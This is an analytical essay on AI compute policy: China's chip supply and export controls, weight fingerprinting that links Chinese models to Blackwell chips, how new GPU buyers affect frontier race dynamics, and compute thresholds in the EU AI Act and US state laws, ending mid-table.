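Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over a million H100-equivalents. Anthropic alone had about that much. China's share has fallen over time because purchases elsewhere grew faster.

The estimate leaves out rented and smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled compute at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Including it would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%, or about 9% at the median. That would be a large gain for Chinese developers, but their total would still be far below the American one.

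Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI, which attributes the change to the interruption in Nvidia's sales after the H20 restrictions. The comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate how Huawei's chips perform in practice.

Chinese companies could design good AI chips by 2025, but they still could not make enough of them. Huawei's leading chip that year, the Ascend 910C, was roughly comparable to the H100, but American officials estimated that the company could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Even if every one had matched an H100, together they would have provided less than half the computing power of the Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic. China also had almost no domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, and its chip designers depended on Western design software.

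Some developers train on non-Nvidia chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, states that it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on clusters of specialised AI chips. One successful run is evidence that this is possible, but it doesn't show how much longer the work took or whether there are enough such chips for the rest of the industry.

### What did the developers achieve?

The Chinese companies with strong models are varied. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, Xiaomi makes phones and cars, and Moonshot is a start-up. Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025.

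Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all matched or beat Reflection's Beam on command-line work. The evidence for Alibaba is less direct because it keeps its best models closed, but G42 and Meta both used its open Qwen models. The position of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash is less certain because the main evidence is the company's own tests.

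The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It warned against generalising from that result. The warning is sensible because a developer can improve one skill quickly by training for it, and K3's results vary a lot between web design and research-level physics. Still, the institute's estimate is close to Epoch AI's, which puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Dario Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is longer, but he runs a competitor and has long supported export controls.

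A lag of several months fits either view of the controls. How the developers trained these models matters more, and new evidence on that appeared in November.

### Traces of Blackwell chips

A neural network starts with random parameters, which a GPU generates from a number called a seed. The values depend partly on the GPU's design, including how many processor cores it has. Training changes the parameters but leaves faint traces of the starting values. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes how the lab's researcher Will DePue recovered these traces from published models and searched for the combination of seed and hardware that would reproduce them.

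Six recent models from four Chinese developers matched Blackwell chips. Nobody has reported a licence to export those chips to China. The table shows the change for each developer and an estimate of how many chips the newer model's final run needed.

| Developer | Last model started on Hopper | Model started on Blackwell | Blackwell GPUs (best estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 2,000–2,500 |
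| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 1,100–1,650 |

The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The matches for the six models are also unlikely to be due to chance. In a search of about 6 trillion combinations, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation, but the strongest match for each of the six models was at least 49 standard deviations above it.

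The fingerprint identifies the kind of chip that created a model's starting parameters; that the same kind was used for training is an inference. A developer could create the starting parameters on one kind of chip and train the model on another, though there is little obvious reason to. Specially configured AMD chips could produce the same pattern, but DePue ruled them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for the others. The result makes it unlikely that DeepSeek trained V4 mainly on Huawei chips, but it may have used them for some of the work.

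The fingerprints also don't show where the chips were, and the developers may have rented them abroad when that appeared to be legal. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report about a site in Malaysia that was installing roughly 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance, about 120 times the number the new limit allows without a licence.

The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and Tencent all had fingerprints that matched Hopper chips, so good models don't require Blackwell. But a Hopper fingerprint can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200, so this evidence doesn't show whether those companies used chips the rules allowed them to buy.

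### Did the controls fail?

DeepSeek's V3 matched a Meta model trained with far more GPU time. Moonshot then came close to the frontier with perhaps 3,000 Blackwells. If the controls were meant to keep Chinese models far behind, a lag of four to seven months is a poor result after four years.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made a different argument against the controls. He thought keeping American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Huawei's rise fits his argument, as does Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s now that domestic alternatives exist. But Beijing had reasons to want its own chip industry before 2022, and the controls on chip-making equipment and memory limit how fast that industry can grow.

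DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the October 2022 rule had left legal. The model is therefore good evidence that the rule had a gap, but it can't show how well developers do without restricted chips. V4 and K3 can't show this either if their developers trained them on Blackwells.

Three thousand GB200s are equivalent to about 7,600 H100s, or less than 1% of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies. Export controls that leave a country with a million H100-equivalents cannot stop a well-funded developer from assembling enough for one training run of this size. Such runs would be possible even if the controls severely limited everything else Chinese developers wanted to do.

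### Or do they work slowly?

Export controls leave a country with the chips it already has, so Chinese developers can still use the H800s that Nvidia sold before October 2023, and better algorithms have made each chip more useful. The restrictions should matter more as American companies install newer chips by the million and Chinese companies can't. The shortage should affect experiments and inference first, since they use most of a developer's compute.

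Several Chinese executives have described such shortages. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that OpenAI put huge amounts of compute into research on its next models, while his team used most of its resources to meet customers' demand. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule on renting "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

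Chinese developers have some interest in stressing their chip shortage, because it makes their models look more impressive and may help them get chips from their own government. But Moonshot turned away new subscribers after it released K3, which a company with spare chips would be unlikely to do.

There is less evidence that controls reduce the number of competitors. China has more serious developers of open-weight models than the United States does. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent, Ant Group, StepFun and Meituan have all published large models. The number that can afford to stay near the frontier may fall as training gets more expensive, but it hasn't yet.

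American policy explains only part of the gap in compute. Some of the gap comes from a lack of money. Zhipu's disclosed spending of $216 million on research and development compute would rent only about 12,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour. A company with that budget would have far less compute than Anthropic even if it could buy any chip. And if 600,000 H200s really are sitting in Hong Kong, Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortage.

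The biggest weakness of the delay argument is that its supporters can always say the effect is still to come, so it needs a numerical prediction. On Ho and colleagues' 2025 scale, a developer whose compute fell from a tenth of the leaders' to a thirtieth should see its lag grow from about eight months to a year. So far there's little sign of this. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI's latest estimate of the average lag for open-weight models is only a month longer than its earlier one. That change is too small to mean much, especially as distillation can hide some of the effect of having fewer chips.

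### What evidence would settle it?

The November rule could test how much the controls matter. If it works, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group will find it much harder to rent Blackwells after February 2027. The same fingerprinting method could show whether their later models began training on Hopper or Huawei chips. If those models kept pace with the American leaders, that would be strong evidence that the controls matter little. If the four developers fell back towards Chinese competitors that never had Blackwells, or the whole group fell further behind the frontier, the delay argument would be much stronger. The results would take time, because most models released in early 2027 will have started training before the deadline.

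Company accounts would also help. A developer short of chips can cut experiments to protect its final training run, so that run should use an unusually large share of its research compute. The share was higher at Zhipu and MiniMax than at OpenAI, but small developers might have a higher share even with enough chips. Several years of figures from the same companies would be more informative, particularly alongside prices, usage limits and waiting lists for their services.

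Beijing could test whether a lack of chips is holding Chinese developers back by letting in the H200s, which would increase the country's recorded stock by more than half. If developers then released models more often, stopped turning customers away and closed some of the gap over the next year or so, chips must have been the constraint. If they did none of this, the explanation would more likely be money, methods or people.

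## Do new buyers speed up progress at the frontier?

A new buyer of GPUs probably speeds up the leading developers in some ways and slows them down in others, and nobody has measured the net effect. The slowing effect is easier to estimate. If SpaceXAI's four largest competitors had owned its whole fleet at the end of 2025, they would have been about four weeks further ahead in building up their compute. The speeding effect depends mostly on how executives respond to competition, and the evidence on that consists of public statements, press reports and a few changes of plan.

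### How a latecomer can help or hinder the leaders

A leader that sees a rival catching up may buy more chips, put more of its compute into research or release a model sooner than planned. An early release changes what the public can use but doesn't improve the leader's best internal model. Extra research spending advances the frontier, but only after the chips arrive and the experiments work.

A latecomer's orders also give chip makers money and a reason to expand. In the short run the number of chips is nearly fixed, so the latecomer's purchases leave fewer for everyone else. Over several years manufacturers can build more factories, and the leaders can buy some of the extra output. But SpaceXAI had only 3–4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so its orders alone can't have changed manufacturers' plans much. Meta's orders may have, since it owned about a tenth of the world's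 AI compute.

Knowledge spreads more easily than hardware. DeepSeek published its models and a detailed account of how it trained them, which the leading developers could read. Researchers also move in both directions between newcomers and leaders. xAI and Meta hired experienced people who might otherwise have worked for a leading developer, but two of Thinking Machines' co-founders later went back to OpenAI, presumably taking what they had learned with them.

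A latecomer can also end up supplying the leaders directly, as SpaceX does when it rents chips to Anthropic and Google.

Competition for chips should slow the leaders by raising prices or making them wait. But Epoch AI suggests that most of the pressure on prices in early 2026 probably came from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. Their demand therefore probably hurt newcomers looking for chips that spring more than the reverse.

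### A race with no clock

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

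A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning when a rival would otherwise have won is worth *s* × *e*. But with *n* equally careful teams, the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

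s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at 1, if the formula gives more than that. Adding teams reduces safety because each team has less chance of winning anyway, and so less to lose by taking a risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability or everybody's. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
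|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, except when skill matters most and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team. A newcomer therefore affects how careful the leader is only if it takes second place. If this describes the industry well, xAI put the most pressure on the leaders to be less careful around July 2025, when it released Grok 4, and much less once it had fallen behind.

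The model can't show whether xAI made anyone faster, because it doesn't include time. In the model, some team always builds the AI, and adding teams changes how safe it is. Cutting corners presumably saves time in real life, but evidence for that has to come from outside the model.

### Models with time and resources in them

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does include time. Each lab in his model decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving sooner improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab therefore accepts another month's delay only if the reduction in risk is large enough, and with *N* labs the required reduction is

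N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Adding a lab raises both terms, because each lab then bears a smaller share of the risk it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from.

Gan applies this to the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 27.7 months with two labs, 18 with three and 14.6 with four. The 18 months is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the strength of competition between labs to match it. The other two figures show the direction of the effect, but they aren't forecasts.

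The result is also hard to apply to a newcomer buying GPUs. Each extra lab in Gan's model comes with its own full set of chips, but at least some of the chips a real newcomer buys would otherwise have gone to other developers.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that share a fixed pool of resources and divide their portions between speed and safety. Splitting the same pool among more firms increases total speed, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. So new buyers who take chips from the leaders won't necessarily slow the race, because the leaders may respond by putting a smaller share of their remaining chips into safety.

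Their model differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues in the other effects a newcomer can have. In it, giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but when there are only a few firms it can also lower the risk, because they can do more safety work. The newcomer's aims matter too. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a public project which put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful. A government buying a large cluster could therefore calm the race or add to it, depending on what it wanted the cluster for.

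Rivals may also hold back because they fear the same disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other do so. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady pace. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, a leader that has got too far ahead stops and waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate risk, racing and waiting can both be stable.

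In this model, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that ignorance is safest. The results seem to differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't react, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is.

All these models assume that players weigh the risk sensibly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race game with three levels of maximum risk. Their unsafe choices depended on the state of the competition rather than the level of risk. If companies behave the same way, latecomers are the biggest worry. But a game played by individuals is weak evidence about companies with boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake.

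### How did rivals react to Colossus?

xAI brought Colossus online around the start of September 2024. Musk called it the most powerful AI training system in the world and said it would double in size within months, according to Fortune (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly worried that Musk could soon have more compute than OpenAI and Microsoft. Semafor, which relayed that report, doubted that xAI had enough electricity to run all 100,000 GPUs at once. It also quoted Reid Hoffman, who helped found OpenAI, as saying that Musk was still catching up.

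Hoffman was closer to the truth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Even if Colossus had doubled in size, it would have had little more than half that. A year later, OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI.

OpenAI's growth did not obviously speed up after Colossus opened, although OpenAI might have stayed ahead because it was worried, in which case growth should have picked up. Its power capacity tripled from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024, then grew 3.2 times to 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company planned to triple its compute spending in 2026.

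This doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The 0.2 is rounded, so growth in 2024 could have been anywhere from about twofold to fourfold. OpenAI might also have slowed down without a rival like xAI, since tripling gets harder every year. The press reported only that Altman was worried, which doesn't show that he decided to buy more chips.

### How did they react to DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and its chatbot soon became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion. DeepSeek's success had appeared to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*.

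OpenAI's response to DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case of a latecomer changing a leader's plans. Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. OpenAI released o3-mini a few days later. Altman's statement shows that he intended to release some models sooner, but it is unclear whether o3-mini was one of them, or how many days or weeks its date moved. OpenAI had already shown the o3 family to the public before the alarm over DeepSeek, so the model was well advanced by then.

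Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that Altman also said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source and needed a different strategy. In the same week, he conceded that OpenAI had lost some of its lead, according to the technology journalist Pastor. OpenAI has since published open models, and Meta reportedly used some of them when it trained Muse Spark. So one latecomer may have helped another by prompting OpenAI, the leader both were chasing, to publish open models.

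There's less evidence that R1 changed what the leaders spent. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate plan for new data centres was already public before the shares fell, according to Fortune (2025). Altman said in his reply to R1 that more computing was now more important than ever (BGR, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*), but he was defending a plan he already had.

Meta also announced its budget before Nvidia's shares fell. On 24 January, three days before the fall and only four days after R1's release, it said it would spend $60–65 billion on capital projects in 2025. It eventually spent $72 billion. DeepSeek may have contributed to the increase, but so may many other things. DeepSeek's effect on Meta's methods is clearer, because Zuckerberg told investors the week Nvidia's shares fell that Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances. Meta made much larger changes, a hiring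 spree and a new laboratory, after Llama 4 disappointed people in the spring.

Hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70% in 2025 and the world's stock of AI compute tripled, so the investors who sold Nvidia shares were wrong to bet that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Some venture capitalists told Fortune that DeepSeek could make them rethink their support for closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI later raised money at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars, so if those investors did pull back, others replaced them.

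DeepSeek frightened people because it seemed to have done so much with so few chips. It is good evidence that a strong rival model can lead a frontier developer to release its models sooner, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a buyer acquires an enormous cluster and trains a mediocre model.

### Looking for an effect on capability

OpenAI, Anthropic or Google set every record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so no latecomer's model has directly moved the frontier on this measure. Meta's Muse Wonder came out after Astra. Latecomers have done better on other measures, and Grok 3 and Grok 4 each led one for a few weeks.

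Progress on the ECI has also sped up, and Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. Colossus opened about five months later, and Grok 3 didn't appear until February 2025. Colossus therefore can't have started the faster trend by producing better models or by alarming competitors once it was running.

Meta's plan for 350,000 H100s came too late to have affected the models of April 2024, but earlier purchases could have. Inflection announced its 22,000-GPU cluster in the summer of 2023, which left the leaders enough time to react. However, they were already racing one another, with Google trying to catch OpenAI after the success of ChatGPT. Inflection, a chatbot company with a few dozen employees, seems unlikely to have added much to that pressure.

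The dates don't rule out that latecomers kept the faster trend going after it began. Even if the leaders set every record, competition from xAI, Meta and DeepSeek could have led them to do so sooner. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without these rivals. Leading developers also began putting much more effort into reinforcement learning in 2024, and that alone might explain much of the speedup.

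Release dates are hard to interpret as evidence that xAI sped up its competitors. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5 within a month of Grok 4. Training models like these takes longer than a month, so the Grok releases can't have prompted Anthropic or OpenAI to build them, but they might have affected when the public got them. Because the ECI scores only models that outsiders can test, an earlier release would look like faster progress on the index even if the developers' internal work had gone no faster.

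### What if the leaders had had SpaceXAI's chips?

The effect on the leaders of losing chips to a latecomer is easier to quantify. By Epoch AI's median estimates, SpaceXAI had 615,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, and the other four large American developers had 5.512 million combined. If SpaceXAI's chips had gone to those four in proportion to what they already had, each would have had about 11% more (615,000 ÷ 5,512,000).

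OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a fleet takes this long to grow by 11%:

ln(1.112) ÷ ln(4) = 0.076 years, or about 28 days

So SpaceXAI's purchases set the others back by perhaps four weeks of growth, though the uncertainty is considerable. If SpaceXAI is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and everyone else is at the top, the setback is 17 days. In the reverse case, it is 46 days. The estimates are very unlikely to all be wrong in such a coordinated way, so the truth is probably well inside that range.

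The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions about who would have got the chips.

| Chips | Who gets them instead | Extra compute | Days of growth at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's | The other four developers | 11% | 28 |
| SpaceXAI's | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 14% | 34 |
| SpaceXAI's and Meta Superintelligence Labs' | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 36% | 80 |
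| SpaceXAI's | Everyone else in the world with AI chips | 4% | 10 |

The last row may be the most realistic. Roughly half or more of the AI compute running at the time was outside the five large developers, so the chips SpaceXAI gave up would not necessarily all have gone to its closest competitors. Some would have gone to companies that choose advertisements or generate videos. But the leaders wanted more chips and could pay for them, so they might have got more than their usual share.

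All four rows assume that the chips would have been made anyway. If Nvidia and its suppliers made any extra chips because xAI was buying, the other buyers lost less than the rows show. The calculation also ignores the buildings and electricity needed to run the chips, and another buyer might have taken much longer than xAI to get them running.

On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, 11% more training compute, or about four weeks of compute growth, adds about as much capability as the frontier gains in 12 days, because better methods also contribute to progress. This estimate leaves out the extra experiments that more chips would allow. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. If he's right, 11% more compute would make research about 5% faster, gaining the leaders almost three weeks for every year they kept the extra chips.

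The chips probably also helped xAI less than they would have helped a leader. Training leaves GPUs idle between bursts of work, and The Information cites xAI, which has roughly 500,000, as an example of a large developer that has had trouble keeping its GPUs in use. xAI's own research therefore gained less than the leaders' research lost, though the idle time didn't slow the leaders any more than the table implies.

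Then SpaceX began renting the chips out. Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic leased all of it in May 2026. If Anthropic's compute had been growing fourfold a year since December, it would have had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents by then, and the lease would have added 16%, or about 38 days of growth. If Anthropic was growing faster than that, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the lease equaled fewer days of growth.

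The lease shows how a latecomer's purchases can slow a leader down and later help it. For about 20 months, xAI used the chips in Colossus or left them idle while Anthropic looked for compute elsewhere. Then Anthropic leased the large, finished data centre when chips were scarce. Anthropic might have been better off if a cloud company had bought the same chips in 2024 and rented them to it from the start, but that company might have rented them to OpenAI instead.

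Anthropic seems to have used Colossus mostly to serve customers, so the 38 days shouldn't be read as 38 days of faster research. But serving customers on rented chips frees other chips for experiments and brings in money to buy more. Only Anthropic knows how much of the new capacity reached research in this way.

### Does buying early prevent a later jump?

Buying chips early might make AI development safer, even if it makes it faster. If developers hold back for a few years while factories keep making chips, a stock of unused computing power builds up, known as a compute overhang. Capability could then jump with little warning when someone uses it all. If developers instead buy and use chips as they become available, the argument goes, progress comes in smaller steps, and society has more chance to notice problems and fix them. OpenAI argued in 2023 that reaching advanced AI sooner could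 be safer, partly for this reason.

Gan's model shows how an overhang would work, because compute in it doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Suppose all the labs stop capability research for a year at the start of the 18-month period. When they resume, they have four times as much compute, so research goes twice as fast. Work that would have taken 18 months now takes about 11, so the year's pause delays the end by only about five months.

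One reply is that chips don't pile up unless somebody pays for them. If developers stopped buying during a pause, Nvidia would order fewer chips and its suppliers would build fewer factories. Less hardware would be available when the pause ended, and making more would take years. A latecomer that buys early helps pay for the factories that will supply the next generation of chips, so it may leave more computing power available later.

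The overhang argument is stronger for a short pause than for a long one. Chip makers plan years ahead, and data centres already under construction would still be filled with chips during a pause of a few months. The argument is also stronger if only research stops, because developers would keep buying chips to serve their customers and could switch those chips to research when the pause ended. Algorithms could also improve during the pause, unless it covered the people who invent them.

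Even then, the rush after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous than steady progress would have been. Safety research could continue while capability research stopped, and in Gan's calibration an extra year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Whether that outweighs the danger of moving twice as fast depends on unknowns such as how much safety researchers can learn without stronger models to study.

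None of this does much to justify a latecomer buying chips it can't use. If more than half of Colossus sat idle in 2025, xAI had created a small overhang. Anthropic then took over the whole site in a single deal.

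## Why do AI laws count compute, and whom do their thresholds catch?

The European Union and three American states place extra duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of compute to train. The EU's threshold, 10^25 FLOP, probably catches DeepSeek and Moonshot. The American threshold is ten times as high, and the strictest duties above it apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with billions from investors and no customers could therefore train a model on the scale of GPT-4.5 and avoid the strictest duties.

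### Why regulate an input?

Safety law usually deals with finished products, which Sastry and colleagues argue is too late for the most capable AI models. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters or a thief copies them, anyone with a modest amount of hardware can run the model, and no regulator will find every copy. A model can also cause harm before its release, while its developer uses it internally. To act earlier, a government needs something it can observe during development.

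Sastry and colleagues think compute suits this purpose best. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply chips, whereas nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is public. It is quantifiable, because each chip has a known speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, since only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs to print the most advanced chips. Skilled researchers matter too, but a government can't easily measure talent, and civil liberties rightly limit its control over where people work.

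They compare AI chips to uranium, which is also hard to produce, easy to measure and useful for both good and harmful purposes. They admit the comparison is imperfect, partly because a capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium.

A government could use compute to find out who is building powerful AI, for example by requiring developers and cloud companies to report large training runs. It could also influence who gets compute and for what, as India's subsidised GPUs and the EU's shared supercomputers already do on a small scale. Finally, it could enforce rules by restricting access to compute. A cloud company might have to refuse a large job until the customer submits an audit of its model, and export controls deny some customers the chips altogether. Sastry and his co-authors disagree among themselves about which of these policies are desirable.

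They also concede that regulating compute carries serious risks. Reports from cloud companies could expose trade secrets or private information, and a leak could help competitors and hostile states copy a model. A government that decides who gets compute has power over something much of the economy needs. It could use that power to suppress dissent, or large companies could persuade it to write rules that suit them. Such rules are probably a newcomer's most immediate worry. Strict controls also give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain, which would leave regulators with less to observe.

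To limit these risks, Sastry and colleagues would apply the rules only to industrial-scale AI computing. This would affect very few people, since data-centre AI chips made up only about 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. They would use advance controls only for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, and would review every threshold at least once a year.

### The thresholds in law

A threshold in FLOP is easier to picture as hardware. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so

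10^25 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 3,250 chips

and 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rent is about $14 million for the smaller run and $140 million for the larger one.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Revenue or spending condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks |
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Report to the federal government |
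| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue for the full duties | Basic: release report, incident reports within 15 days. Full: published safety framework and risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Like California's, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register and help pay for the regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Like California's, but incident reports within 72 hours; yearly outside audit of large developers from 2028 |

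The EU AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", as Koessler and colleagues explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose such a risk, but its developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it thinks the model is capable enough. Neither the presumption nor the designation depends on the developer's revenue.

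President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used the 10^26 figure, as Sastry and colleagues note. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help someone design a weapon. About 33 H100s could do that much computation in 90 days.

The order also required companies to report any cluster they owned that had fast networking within a single data centre and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. The 100,000 H100s that xAI first installed in Colossus have a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^19 on 16-bit numbers, just under the limit. On 8-bit numbers, their peak is nearly twice the limit. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

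California enacted SB 53 that September. Under the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has some basic duties. The developer must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. It must not mislead people about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

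A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including the revenue of companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

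New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers then replaced most of the text with California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

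Some differences remain in the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Large developers must file a statement identifying their main owners and renew it at least every two years. The act exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Parts of the law take effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not start until 2028.

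According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have set a de facto national standard because they use nearly the same definitions. The federal government may not leave it in place. In December 2025, Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois passed its law despite the order.

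### Which latecomers fall under them?

All four remaining laws count the compute used to train a model, so a company doesn't trigger them by buying GPUs. The 35,000 GB300s that G42 has permission to import could do 10^26 FLOP in about a month. But G42 has no duties under these thresholds unless it trains a large enough model and either trains it or offers it in one of these places.

The next table applies the thresholds to earlier estimates of training compute and to one imaginary run. It ignores when the laws took effect.

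| Developer and model | Training FLOP | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute, Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Reflection, Beam | 0.7–1.6 × 10^25 | Uncertain | Below |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | At least 9.7 × 10^24 | Probably above | Below |
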